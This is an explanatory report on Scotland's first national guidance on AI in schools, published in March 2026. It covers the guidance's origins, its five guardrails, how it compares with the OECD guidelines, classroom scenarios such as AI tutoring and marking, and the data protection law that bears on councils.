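# Scotland's first national guidance on AI in schools (March 2026)

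## What was published and how Scotland's schools are run

The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, subtitled "guidelines and guardrails", is Scotland's first national guidance on how teachers and pupils should use AI. The government wrote it with the Educational Institute of Scotland (EIS), the country's largest teaching union, and published it in March 2026, about six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May. Holyrood, Scotland's fortnightly political magazine, reported the news on 25 March in *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so it is advice with no legal force of its own.

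The Scottish Government's document runs to 45 pages, according to the technology news site Futurescot. It opens with two forewords, an introduction and a chapter on context, followed by seven sections. Section 1 sets out five principles, or guardrails: safety and privacy, fairness, service to the curriculum, human connection, and support for teachers. Section 2 answers questions that teachers are likely to have, and Section 3 gives examples from schools. Section 4 covers councils and their data protection duties, Section 5 defines terms, Section 6 discusses the ethics of AI, and Section 7 lists vetted resources. Two cross-references don't match this numbering, perhaps because the order changed late in drafting. They direct readers to Section 3 for teachers' resources and Section 5 for ethics.

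In the Scottish Government's official announcement, *AI guidance for schools*, Jenny Gilruth, then Education Secretary, said she was "absolutely clear that technology will never replace the role of the teacher". She said pupils should use AI to support creativity, critical thinking and personalised learning, and teachers should have the confidence and autonomy to decide when it adds something. Andrea Bradley, General Secretary of the EIS, called AI a tool for teachers that "must never be a replacement for them or their professional judgement". She said the government and the union had "co-created" the guardrails for cases "where teachers choose to use AI", wording that assumes they have a choice. Neither mentioned cheating at the launch, but STV News headlined its television report *Pupils warned not to copy and paste from AI for homework*.

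### Who runs what

The Scottish Government sets education policy, but Scotland's 32 councils run the schools under the Education (Scotland) Act 1980. The official documents call these councils local authorities. They employ the teachers in state schools and decide with the schools how to deliver education locally. They are also the data controllers, the bodies legally responsible for how schools use personal data. Independent schools and the few schools that receive a grant directly from the government are their own data controllers.

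This division of labour partly explains why the guidance is non-statutory. The Scottish Government's reasons were that AI in education is changing quickly and that councils need the flexibility to develop their own policies. In the chapter on context, it also says it expects those policies to reflect the national guidance, and each school to agree an approach to AI within its council's policy. Teachers therefore mostly deal with their council's policy and their school's approach, rather than the national guidance itself.

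Several other bodies influence what happens in classrooms. Education Scotland is a government agency that supports quality and improvement in schools. It is leading a long revision of the curriculum, the Curriculum Improvement Cycle, and provides Glow, the national online platform through which councils give schools access to approved software. Qualifications Scotland, which replaced the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), awards school qualifications and sets the rules for assessed work. The General Teaching Council for Scotland keeps the register of teachers and sets their professional standards, which include competence with digital technology.

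The EIS is both a trade union and a professional association, so it bargains over pay and hours and also takes positions on teaching itself. It bargains in the Scottish Negotiating Committee for Teachers and, on matters left to each area, in local committees. The guidance does not change any agreement made there. The Scottish Government's position is that employers who want to introduce AI in a way that affects teachers' conditions of service should negotiate this in those committees.

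Suppose a chemistry teacher wants her class to put questions about reaction rates to Gemini, Google's chatbot. She can judge whether this suits the lesson, but her council's policy determines whether she may do it. Glow offers Gemini in areas where the council has switched on Google's software. According to the Scottish Government, however, only staff could use it when the guidance came out, so her pupils could not get access through Glow. If the work counted towards a qualification, the rules of Qualifications Scotland would also apply. And if the council wanted every chemistry teacher to do the same, it might have to take the plan to the local negotiating committee.

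### What "generative AI" means

Most of the worry about AI in schools concerns generative AI, which the Scottish Government defines as AI that generates text, images, audio, video or other media in response to a user's prompt. It gives ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples. Developers train these systems to learn the patterns in a very large amount of existing material. A text system then builds its reply piece by piece, each time adding something that is likely to come next, given the user's request and the reply so far. This basic procedure does not guarantee that the result is true, so a fluent answer can contain invented facts.

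The same procedure carries over any slant in the training material. Education Scotland's *The World of AI!*, an online guide for teachers, gives the example of a picture of a chief executive. A system whose training material mostly shows men in that role will tend to draw a man. A user can get a woman of colour by asking for one, but the training material is still skewed, so the system will still tend to draw a man for anyone who doesn't ask.

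The Scottish Government's definition of generative AI is a little misleading where it describes the technology as "continually developing as it processes more data and receives feedback". A teacher might conclude that the system learns from each class that uses it, but the underlying model generally changes only when its developer trains it. The developer can keep pupils' questions and use them in later training, which is a good part of why data protection takes up so much of the guidance.

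The guidance applies to all AI, not only generative AI. A streaming service that recommends films uses AI, and so does a maths program that gives a pupil harder or easier questions based on her last few answers (officially called adaptive learning). The guidance gives two definitions of AI in general, both from the Scottish AI Alliance, the partnership that carries out the national AI strategy, and does not choose between them. This probably does no harm in practice, because a school deciding whether to buy a program has to look at what it does with pupils' data and for their learning, whichever definition the school prefers.

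### Early calls for national advice

The EIS begins its foreword to the Scottish Government document with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Teachers' first concern, it recalls, was how to confirm that coursework was a pupil's own. Broader questions followed about how AI would affect learning, wellbeing and the professional role of teachers. The union writes that until the guidance appeared, teachers and schools had largely "had to work out AI for themselves", which it considers risky and a limit on responsible use.

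People had been asking for something better for almost three years. The most specific request is in *It's Our Future*, the June 2023 report of the Independent Review of Qualifications and Assessment, better known as the Hayward report after the review's leader, Professor Louise Hayward. The report was mainly about examinations, but it had a chapter on AI, and Recommendation 12 was that the government should set up a cross-sector commission "as a matter of urgency". The commission was to produce a shared position on the values that should govern AI in education and a set of guiding principles. Hayward's group opposed banning tools such as ChatGPT. It wanted learners and teachers to be supported in using them, and thought schools, colleges and universities would benefit from a common approach.

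The group treated its recommendation as urgent even though it did not expect very much from the technology. It relied on an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who advised people to calm down about ChatGPT and doubted that the next generations of the software would make significant progress. That forecast has proved wrong, but the recommendation did not depend on it, and if anything the case for guiding principles became stronger as the systems improved.

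The government's international advisers also proposed, in a report covering 2021 to 2023 that the Scottish Government published, that it "immediately set in train work" on the promise and dangers of AI in education, with input from students and teachers. In November 2023, Judy Robertson, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, repeated Hayward's call for a commission in her presentation *AI and Education*. The government did not formally reply to the Hayward report as a whole until 19 September 2024, when Gilruth told the Scottish Parliament its plans for qualifications in *Independent Review of Qualifications and Assessment*.

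Six weeks after that speech, the Association of Directors of Education in Scotland (ADES), whose members run education in the councils, added its own request. ADES and the Staff College, which trains leaders of children's services, had commissioned research with more than 200 pupils and 100 teachers. *Call for 'AI learning assistants' to be piloted in Scottish schools* (2024), an article in the education magazine Tes, reported that teachers were already using ChatGPT and Copilot to plan lessons, write quizzes and help with marking. Some did this at home because the school network blocked the sites. In a survey with 211 respondents, 93.4 per cent of teachers said AI had a place in Scottish education. People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so that figure may not be a good measure of teachers' views. The complaint about a "lack of clear policies"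 is more useful, because it came from people who were trying to use the tools and did not know what their employer allowed.

The researchers recommended a national framework on the ethics of AI. Sheena Devlin, the president of ADES and a council director of education, said it was now essential for the government and others to provide "clear guidance to all teachers". *Learning Beyond Boundaries*, the 2024 report from the same ADES and Staff College project, called for national AI guidelines so that schools would adopt AI consistently and responsibly. The Scottish Government later used that report as evidence in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*, its assessment of how the guidance affects children's rights.

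### From Reykjavik to publication

The Scottish Government traces the guidance to the International Summit on the Teaching Profession, held in Reykjavik from 24 to 26 March 2025, rather than to any of these requests. At this annual event, education ministers and the leaders of teaching unions meet as equals. The host country organises it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and Education International, the global federation of teaching unions.

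The 2025 summit opened with a seminar on AI. According to ISTP's *Quality Education* (2025), the official report of the event, the background paper was *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI in education*, a set of guidelines that the OECD and Education International had published in 2023. The organisers asked delegates how their countries had followed it. Some countries were writing guidelines with their teaching unions, and others had none. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, said there had been little progress since 2023 in supporting teachers with AI, particularly in training.

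On the last day, each delegation had an hour to agree on three commitments for the coming year. Scotland's first commitment was on AI. Its delegation promised to consider the OECD paper carefully and "create an equivalent set of guidelines and guardrails for the Scotland context" (ISTP, 2025). It also promised to involve local government, to raise any matters that belong in the national negotiating committee, and to look for ways to reduce teachers' workload. Scotland was the only country to promise national guidelines. England's delegation promised AI tools and online resources for teachers, and Estonia's promised to roll out an AI programme in upper secondary schools.

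The guidance describes the same commitment as one to "explore the opportunities and challenges" of AI to inform the creation of guidelines. Gilruth and Bradley made a firmer commitment than that in Reykjavik. It also came with an informal deadline, since delegations report on their progress at the following year's summit.

Scotland now has a set of guiding principles, as Hayward had asked. She had wanted a commission drawn from across education to settle the values first. Instead, a minister and a union leader made a joint promise, and other organisations then commented on the text. The guidance is mainly for people who teach in schools, and it does not provide the common approach across colleges and universities that her group thought would help.

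Drafting began in June 2025. That autumn, four organisations (the Scottish Youth Parliament, Young Scot, Children's Parliament and Children in Scotland) discussed education reform with 70 children and young people aged 7 to 25 on the government's behalf. The main topic was qualifications and assessment, but AI also came up. On 12 November, according to the Scottish Government, officials first contacted the team that handles children's rights impact assessments. That month, the Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland and Children's Parliament commented on a draft, and their comments led to several changes. Officials signed off the impact assessment on 23 January 2026, and the guidance came out two months later, almost exactly a year after the promise in Reykjavik.

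The list of others who commented on a draft is fairly long. The Scottish Government names the following:

- the SQA and the General Teaching Council for Scotland
- academics at the University of Edinburgh
- the Scottish AI Alliance
- Connect, an organisation for parents
- ADES and COSLA, the councils' national association
- trade unions

The government says feedback from those listed was broadly positive, with suggested amendments. The list is not exhaustive, but it names no technology company. Unlike the others, the EIS was a joint author.

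### In what sense it was the first

The government announced that the guidance was published "for the first time", which is correct in a narrow sense, but teachers already had some support. In 2025 Education Scotland had an online guide with plain explanations of the technology and a self-evaluation tool for schools, and it had run a project on the AI features in Glow. The guide referred teachers to their council on what pupils could use. The SQA had rules on generative AI, but only for assessed work. Councils had also gone ahead on their own. The Scottish Government acknowledges in the guidance that they were already using a range of commercial AI tools, and asks them to review these.

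Before this guidance, Scotland had no government document on AI that covered school life as a whole, including lesson planning, homework, pupils' data and whether a teacher may refuse to use AI. Each nation of the United Kingdom runs its own school system, and England already had national guidance. Its Department for Education published *Using AI in education*, a set of materials to help school and college leaders introduce AI safely, on 10 June 2025, the same month that work on the Scottish text began.

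## The five guardrails

In practice, "guardrails" mostly refers to the five core principles in Section 1, each of which has a one-line headline and four or five bullet points. The Scottish Government wants schools to apply them to any decision about adopting, using or teaching AI. Councils "should consider" them when they write their own policies. The Scottish Government's definition of guardrails is broader and includes the "rules, policies, guidance and frameworks" that help people use AI responsibly, which would cover the whole document and every council's AI policy.

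All five headlines contain the word "must", and they are probably the only part many people will see. Greenberg, in *Scot Gov Releases New Guidance on AI in Schools*, printed them without the bullet points, and the EIS, in *Annual General Meeting 2026* (2026), promised its members a short video on each principle. The bullet points are much softer than the headlines and contain most of what a teacher would need to know.

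### What each guardrail asks for

The guardrail on safety and privacy largely sets out who decides what. Teachers can decide whether, when and how to use AI in their classrooms, but they must stay within what their council provides and permits. Schools and councils must update their digital technology policies, and should consult teaching unions, pupils and parents when they do. Everyone who uses AI should understand how to protect personal information. For example, a primary teacher who finds a free reading app can't try it with her class unless the council has approved it. She also can't paste the class's reading scores into a personal chatbot account.

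Under equity and fairness, any use of AI must "recognise and address" some pupils' poorer access to devices and the internet. Schools should aim for equitable outcomes, in homework as well as in class. This would rule out history homework that pupils can only do by questioning a chatbot at home, if some of them share one phone with their family. Schools should always ask pupils what they think of AI tools meant to help with a disability or another barrier to learning. The government also wants schools to consider whether pupils in Gaelic-medium education can use AI in Gaelic. If the only approved tool writes poor Gaelic, though, a teacher can't tell from this guardrail whether to use it in English or not use it at all.

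Under the curriculum guardrail, pupils should learn about AI and use it "in appropriate contexts", as part of their entitlement to skills for learning, life and work. But schools should also balance digital and non-digital learning, give priority to learning with other people, and make sure that AI doesn't deskill pupils. A school would go against this advice if it refused to teach anything about AI, or if it taught a whole maths course on tablets. The pupils' entitlement can conflict with teachers' freedom to decline to use AI. If every teacher in a small school declined, the pupils would never use it there. The school would presumably have to find someone willing, but the government does not address this possibility.

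The guardrail on human connection and inclusivity has the strongest wording. AI must "support and enhance, rather than replace" human-centred teaching, and it must not make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. A program that automatically moved a pupil into a lower maths class would break this rule. The bullet points on assessment are milder, saying that teachers should oversee any AI tool that assesses pupils' progress and treat its results as one source among several. The guardrail also says, in strangely weak wording, that AI is "not intended" to replace pupils' work with each other or the teacher's involvement. A school that had no physics teacher and used a chatbot to teach the class for a month would go against this.

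The last guardrail is support for teachers. Here the guidance repeats that teachers should have the power to decide when and how to use AI. It says they should also know when a familiar product has gained AI features, such as when an update adds a writing assistant to the school's word processor. AI should serve educational goals and not "define or control them", so an English department shouldn't drop essays because its software can only mark short answers. The guardrail also bans using AI to monitor or analyse teachers' performance.

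### How strong the wording is

The five guardrails contain only two bans without exceptions, one on AI decisions and one on monitoring teachers. Neither is legally binding, but both are short, and a teacher or union representative could quote them in a meeting and everyone would know roughly what they meant.

There are more duties (statements with "must"), but most don't identify anyone who has to act. In all five headlines the grammatical subject is AI or its use, and software can't owe anybody a duty. Someone has to make sure a program fosters human connection, perhaps the teacher who picks it or the council that buys it. Only two of the duties in the bullet points fall on people or bodies who could clearly fail to carry them out: teachers must keep to their council's permissions, and schools and councils must update their policies.

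Most of the rest is advice, worded with "should", which lets a school do something else for a good reason. Much of it also depends on judgement, such as what counts as an "appropriate balance" of digital and non-digital learning, so two schools could follow the advice in good faith and end up with very different timetables.

The weakest statements are those in which someone "should be supported" or "empowered" to do something, because the guardrails don't identify who will provide the support. For example, teachers should be supported to get good professional learning, and educators should be supported to make sure that AI tools are accessible and their outputs unbiased. This omission matters most for bias. A teacher can't find out alone whether a reading program underrates pupils who speak another language at home, because she would need results from many classes. A council, the government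 or the developer could collect those results.

The document gives partial answers elsewhere. In its responses to teachers' questions, the Scottish Government says it expects councils to advise teachers on which training resources to trust. Gilruth's foreword mentions a Digital Education and AI Hub at the new Centre for Teaching Excellence. Neither passage mentions time for teachers to use this help.

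### What Scotland did with the international guidelines

Gilruth and Bradley had promised in Reykjavik to write a Scottish equivalent of the OECD's *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023). The OECD and Education International revised that text after consulting countries and experts. It has nine headings, each with a short recommendation and several paragraphs of explanation. Most recommendations are addressed to "educational jurisdictions", meaning the governments and other authorities that run school systems.

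| Heading in the international guidelines | What the OECD and Education International recommended | What Scotland did |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Authorities should build digital infrastructure that every pupil and teacher can use, in and out of school | Changed: those who use AI must take account of unequal access |
| Digital learning resources | Authorities should supply good resources, for teachers to use at their discretion | Kept the discretion, and added a list of vetted resources |
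| Teacher agency and professional learning | Teachers should choose their tools and the form of their training, and need time for it | Kept the choice of whether to use AI; dropped time and the choice of training |
| Wellbeing | Authorities should put wellbeing first, balance digital with other activities, and write guidelines on digital communications with teachers | Kept the balance, under the curriculum; dropped the communications guidelines |
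| Co-creation of tools | Teachers and pupils should help to design AI tools | Moved to the introduction, as something councils will increasingly need to support |
| Research | Authorities should foster research that teachers can carry out in their own classrooms | Reduced to support for evaluating tools, with input from teachers |
| Ethics, safety and data protection | Authorities should give clear guidance and possibly ready-negotiated contracts, test for bias, and negotiate the use of teachers' data | Kept and put first, without the contracts; added the ban on monitoring performance |
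| Transparency, explainability and negotiation | Authorities should explain high-stakes tools and negotiate their use with everyone concerned | Moved transparency to other sections; narrowed negotiation to teachers' conditions of service |
| Human support and alternatives | People should get prompt human help and, where appropriate, an alternative to the AI tool | Dropped as a principle; objections go through schools' existing procedures |

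The largest change is that most of the tasks in the international guidelines are for governments, while most of those in the Scottish ones are for teachers, schools and councils. That is partly reasonable, since the Scottish Government was writing for people who work in schools. But it has an odd result for connectivity. The OECD wanted governments to provide devices and connections, and added that uneven access was not in itself a reason to give up the benefits of technology. In Scotland, teachers have to allow for pupils without devices when they set homework, and the guidance doesn't give them the same reassurance. The Scottish Government acknowledges the problem in its chapter on context and says it is continuing to "advance a digital vision".

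The guardrails also omit the only "must" in the nine recommendations, that authorities must discuss and negotiate the use of high-stakes digital tools with all educational stakeholders. Under the guidance, schools and councils should consult when they update their policies, and employers have to negotiate if AI affects teachers' conditions of service. Suppose a council bought software to advise on which pupils should take Higher maths, a course that many university degrees require. If teachers' hours and duties stayed the same, it might not have to negotiate, although the tool would matter a great deal to pupils and their parents.

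The omission of the human alternative is easier to defend. The OECD wanted an alternative mainly where the stakes were high, such as in an important test, and did not think every family could opt out of a school's software. Scotland has instead banned AI from making any decisions for teachers. If a teacher makes every decision, a pupil already has a human to go to. But it is unclear how far the ban reaches, and therefore how well it replaces the alternative.

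Besides its two prohibitions, Scotland added the point about Gaelic and a basis in children's rights. It also made learning about AI part of pupils' entitlement, whereas the OECD and Education International had treated it as part of digital skills and safety. The OECD (2026) has since recommended that pupils build knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with tools made for education, and only then with general-purpose ones. The guardrails set no such order, so teachers have to work out for themselves whether a 12-year-old should learn to write a summary before asking Gemini for one.

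### The six ethical considerations

In Section 6, near the end of the document, the Scottish Government gives another set of "core principles", for ethical AI: fairness, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy, and human agency and oversight. It does not explain how these six relate to the five guardrails. Fairness and privacy largely repeat the guardrails, and human oversight again relies on teachers' professional judgement. The six principles are mostly not specific to schools, and none covers the curriculum or support for teachers.

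Under the entry on accountability, schools "and the national education system" must take responsibility for the effects of their AI systems and set up ways to review them. No guardrail puts a duty on anyone above council level, so this is a stronger demand on national bodies than anything in Section 1, and it would have been more useful there. The guardrails also lack a separate requirement for reliability, although the Scottish Government warns in its introduction that AI tools for education vary in how well they work.

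Transparency is difficult to apply. Under Section 6, it should be clear how AI systems produce their outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude every generative AI tool that the guidance mentions. The OECD and Education International acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet fully explain how generative AI works. They wanted schools and families to know, at a minimum, what factors a tool takes into account. The Scottish text sets no such minimum. Its stated purpose, however, is for teachers and pupils to understand what a tool can and can't do, and a decent explanation could achieve that without covering how the model works.

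Section 6 begins with the social, environmental and political harm that an ethical approach should help prevent, and suggests considering whether AI "is required at all". Yet neither list includes an environmental principle. Children's Parliament had asked for a more explicit reference to the environment. The Scottish Government responded by adding one to the questions and answers, but it is only a statement that young people are concerned about the environment. Some teachers wanted more. The EIS's *Education Motions* (2026), the agenda for the union's annual meeting that June, includes an amendment from its Edinburgh branch to make understanding AI's environmental impact integral to the union's ethical principles.

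### Testing "support, not replace"

The Scottish Government document contains stronger and weaker versions of the principle that AI should support teaching and not replace it. Gilruth makes the most sweeping claim in her foreword, writing that AI "can never and should never" replace human interaction in classrooms. The EIS insists in its own foreword that AI must not diminish human-centred education "in any way". The guardrail, which is the version schools are supposed to apply, is more moderate. In its impact assessment, the Scottish Government links the principle to workshops with 22 young people aged 13 to 18, who were worried about choice, privacy and creativity, and disliked AI systems that imitate human friendliness.

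None of these versions includes a way to tell support from replacement. A distinction in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) can help. In replacement, AI carries out a teaching task with little or no oversight from the teacher. In complementarity, AI does a limited amount and the teacher stays actively in control. In augmentation, AI does a lot, but the teacher keeps a high degree of control and becomes more capable by working with it. The teacher's control separates replacement from augmentation, since AI may do just as much work in both.

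#### An AI tutor while the teacher is with another group

The guidance would in principle allow a Primary 6 teacher to read with six pupils at one table while eight others practise comprehension with an AI tutor on tablets. The Scottish Government's checklist for teaching and learning uses an AI tutoring system for literacy as its example. The teacher, or another responsible person in the school, must be able to provide "appropriate supervision and guidance". Elsewhere the Scottish Government calls for "careful supervision". It does not specify whether being in the same room is enough or whether the teacher has to read what the tutor writes.

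It also matters what the tutoring software replaces. The lesson looks the same whether the software replaced a worksheet or a classroom assistant whom the school let go after buying it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) provides some evidence of what a teacher at the other table might miss. The study tested Google's tutoring model with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, using Eedi's maths platform. Human tutors read every message the model drafted before a pupil could see it, and approved about three-quarters unchanged. When they later reviewed their own corrections, they found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts and nothing harmful. The most common reason for a correction, at 44 per cent, was pace, because the model tended to keep asking probing questions when pupils had had enough, and some lost interest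 completely.

Google and Eedi were testing their own products, with older pupils and in a different subject, and a tutor who approves each message supervises far more closely than a teacher across the room. Even so, their results suggest that the Primary 6 teacher should worry less about wrong answers than about a child who has quietly given up. She might well notice that from her seat if she checks on the class often enough.

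The guidance contains no specific advice on chatbots, although the tutor in the trial was one. The Scottish Government removed references to chatbots from the draft after the Children and Young People's Commissioner raised concerns about them. The guidance still names ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of generative AI.

#### Software that sets each pupil's next task

Adaptive software is harder to reconcile with the ban on AI decisions. If 28 pupils each answer 15 maths questions in a lesson, and the program picks every question after the first from their earlier answers, the program makes nearly 400 choices and the teacher makes none. Choosing what a pupil should do next is an ordinary part of teaching, so the ban, read literally, covers all of these choices.

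The Scottish Government can't have meant that. It defines adaptive learning as software that continuously adjusts content and difficulty, with teachers overseeing it, and it describes the aims with approval. Its list of acceptable uses has a more cautious version, in which AI only "suggests" resources and a teacher regularly reviews the suggestions, but no teacher could review 400 suggestions in a lesson. The less cautious arrangement is common. In a review of research on AI tools for teachers, Cukurova and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the generative AI tools worked in roughly this way, with the teacher setting a goal or task and the AI carrying it out.

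The most workable reading is that teachers must make the consequential decisions and can leave minor ones to the program. Software that chooses the questions after a teacher has chosen fractions is supporting her, but software that moves a pupil to an easier course breaks the ban. Small choices can still add up. The program might keep one girl on fractions for three weeks while the rest of the class goes on to percentages, without anyone having decided that she should fall behind. A teacher who saw this in the program's reports and thought the girl needed the practice would be using her judgement, but a teacher who never opened the reports would not. The wording favours checking the reports, but "regularly" is the only indication of how often.

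#### AI marking that the teacher only samples

An English teacher has 90 essays. An AI system gives each one a mark and a written comment, and she reads ten to check that the results are sensible.

The Scottish Government lists copying generic AI feedback without reviewing pupils' work as unacceptable, so the teacher shouldn't return such comments on the 80 essays she hasn't read. The guidance is less clear about marks. It requires teacher oversight of assessment tools, and checking a sample is a kind of oversight. It also describes "overdependence" on AI in assessment as inappropriate, without setting a threshold. However, a mark that affects a pupil's grade looks very much like a decision made on the teacher's behalf. If it is one, the ban on such decisions applies, and checking a bigger sample wouldn't help.

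Yet the Scottish Government's data protection advice tells councils that they must provide human oversight and explainability "if AI makes decisions" about matters such as grading or progression. It is hard to see why councils would need this advice if AI must never make such decisions. The OECD's *Designing safe AI systems for education* (2026) objects to machines making high-stakes decisions on their own, which would be an easier rule to apply. Under that rule, checking a sample of the results would probably be enough for a vocabulary quiz, but not for a grade that decided which course a pupil could take.

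Sampling has practical problems too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the people overseeing an AI grader began by re-marking all the tests themselves, which undid the saving in time. Some then concentrated on particular papers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or a score just below a pass. The English teacher would probably do better to choose her ten essays this way than at random, at least for catching serious mistakes. She would also have to keep checking. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between machine and human markers was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. If that is true of school essays as well, a good result from last term's check may not hold once the developer has changed the model.

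Pupils may also dispute the results. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study with secondary teachers, many students doubted AI scores, especially when a low grade came with a positive comment. Their teachers stepped in to explain and kept the final say over grades. The English teacher could do the same, but only after reading the essay. If she refused, the OECD and Education International guidelines would support a pupil who wanted a human alternative for a high-stakes mark. Under the Scottish guidance, the pupil would use the school's usual procedure for pupils' concerns.

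## Legal force, data protection and checks on tools

The guidance is non-statutory, meaning that no Act requires councils to have regard to it, so a school or council does not break the law simply by ignoring it. With statutory guidance, an Act usually lets ministers issue the guidance and requires councils to have regard to it. A court can then ask whether a council considered the advice and had a good reason for departing from it. A parent can quote the AI guidance in a complaint, and a council that ignored it might look careless, but it has little force of its own beyond that.

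Some passages describe binding duties because they restate data protection law, but the wording doesn't distinguish these duties from advice. The Scottish Government writes that schools and councils "must" update their digital technology policies, which is only advice, and uses the same word for the core data protection principles, which councils have to follow by law. Computer Weekly reported the accountability principle in Section 6 as a responsibility that schools will have, but non-statutory guidance can't create a legal responsibility.

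### How a decision reaches the classroom

With an AI reading tutor for ten-year-olds, for example, a child might read a passage aloud to a tablet and answer questions about it. At the end of the week, her teacher would get an estimate of her reading level.

Ministers take no view on whether any school should have an AI tutor. The Scottish Government describes the guidance as "parameters" and says it contains no detailed advice on particular technologies. The council decides, under its own AI policy, whether to approve the tutor. The school then checks the tutor against its agreed approach and considers how to tell parents about it. The teacher decides whether it suits her class. The Scottish Government gives her six questions to ask first, and if she answers "no" or "don't know" to any of them, she should not use the tool for that purpose.

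A teacher can use an AI tutor in lessons only if the council, the school and the teacher all approve it. A head teacher can't overrule the council's objection. The Scottish Government tells teachers whose council bars AI to follow the council's policy, and suggests that they discuss their needs with managers or council officials. It also says it supports the ethical use of AI in schools, but that support doesn't override a council's ban.

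### Thirty-two councils, one product

The government gives two reasons for making the guidance non-statutory, which are the speed of change in AI and the need for local flexibility. The first seems weaker, because ministers can revise statutory guidance too, although it often takes longer, and the data protection duties apply however fast AI changes. Local flexibility is a better reason, because an island council with slow broadband and a city council that has given every pupil a tablet may sensibly make different choices.

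One objection is that Scotland's 32 councils may reach different decisions about the same product. Some of the questions don't depend on local circumstances. If an AI reading tutor keeps recordings of children's voices for ten years, it does so in every council area, yet each council would have to find this out separately, and small councils have fewer staff to do it. A pupil who moves to another council area might also lose a program she relied on, because her new council had read the same contract and decided against it.

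The Scottish Government knows that the use of AI already varies between councils. It presents the guidance as a way to help councils and schools make their own decisions, and sets no target for making those decisions more consistent.

Councils have since made plans to share some of the work. *Embedding ethical and responsible AI part of new 'action plan'* (O'Sullivan, 2026), published in October, describes the 2026–28 plan of the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government, which supports councils with technology. The office intends to give councils practical advice on adopting AI and to look for opportunities for them to buy systems together. The plan covers council services in general, and one of its aims is to save money by removing duplicate purchases. Still, if councils bought a reading tutor together, one careful investigation of the supplier could replace 32 hurried ones. Each council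 would remain legally responsible for its own pupils' data, so it couldn't simply rely on a neighbour's approval.

### What data protection law requires

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 bind councils whatever the guidance contains, as do their duties under the UNCRC. Data protection law covers the reading tutor because it handles personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. A recording of a child reading is personal data, and so is an estimate that she reads like an eight-year-old. Giving the supplier code numbers instead of names would reduce the risk, but the data would still be personal data for the council, which could match the codes to the pupils.

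A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The Scottish Government tells councils that when they use an outside AI provider, "you are the controller, they are the processor". Councils should want this arrangement, but buying a product doesn't guarantee it. Under the UK GDPR, a supplier that decides for itself what to do with the data becomes a controller for that use. This is most likely to happen when a company uses pupils' recordings to improve its next model.

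The guidance asks councils to prevent this with a data processing agreement, a contract under which the supplier acts only on the council's instructions, but it doesn't mention training specifically. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* tells schools to make sure that a tool does not use pupils' personal data to train AI further, and warns that such use could be a data breach. An explicit ban on training in the contract is probably more important now than a year ago. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, legal reforms that took effect in February 2026 give UK organisations much more freedom to reuse personal data for developing AI.

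Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis, which is one of the justifications listed in the UK GDPR. The Scottish Government suggests "public task", which covers what a public body has to do to carry out its official functions. It says consent is rarely appropriate for public authorities but doesn't explain why. Consent only counts if people give it freely, and a family that depends on the school may not feel able to refuse. People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time. If some parents did so during the school year, the council would have to stop using their children's data and the teacher would have to find those children another way to practise.

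A council that relies on public task as its legal basis must need the data for that task, so it should be able to explain why the program stores recordings if it could work without them. People have a right to object to the use of their data on this basis, and the council must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The guidance doesn't mention this right. It directs parents who object to AI to the school's complaints process, where they may not be told about the right.

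### Decisions made by software alone

The law on automated decisions changed a few weeks before the guidance came out. Until then, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with narrow exceptions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A council may now let software make such a decision about a pupil if the council tells her about it, lets her respond, and gives her a way to contest the result and have a person intervene.

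The old approach now applies mainly to special category data, the law's term for sensitive information such as health, ethnicity and religion. Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains that the restriction still covers significant decisions that rely "entirely or partly" on such data. Schools hold a lot of it. If the tutor used a child's dyslexia diagnosis to decide, with no one else involved, that she should get less demanding books for the year, the stricter rule would probably apply.

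Both sets of rules concern decisions made entirely by automated means, as Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) points out. They don't apply if a teacher considers the program's suggestion and then makes her own decision. Under Article 22A, however, her involvement must be meaningful, and approving 28 recommendations with one click might not qualify.

The Scottish Government doesn't mention the 2025 Act. It refers to the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act, which the new Act amended, so a council that looks up the current versions will find the right rules. Its one sentence on automated decisions, a demand for human oversight and explainability, fits the new law better than the old one. Under the old law, a council would first have had to ask whether it could automate the decision at all. But the sentence leaves out the pupil's right to contest the decision, and the guidance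 doesn't mention the stricter rule for sensitive data.

Timing may explain some of this. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, the month in which drafting of the guidance began, so officials could have anticipated the change but not its exact date. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* says the start date had slipped from 19 December. The regulations that set it are dated 29 January 2026, six days after Scottish officials signed off the impact assessment, and DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) notes criticism of how little warning organisations had. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March, after the Scottish document had come out. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls that draft "relatively dense".

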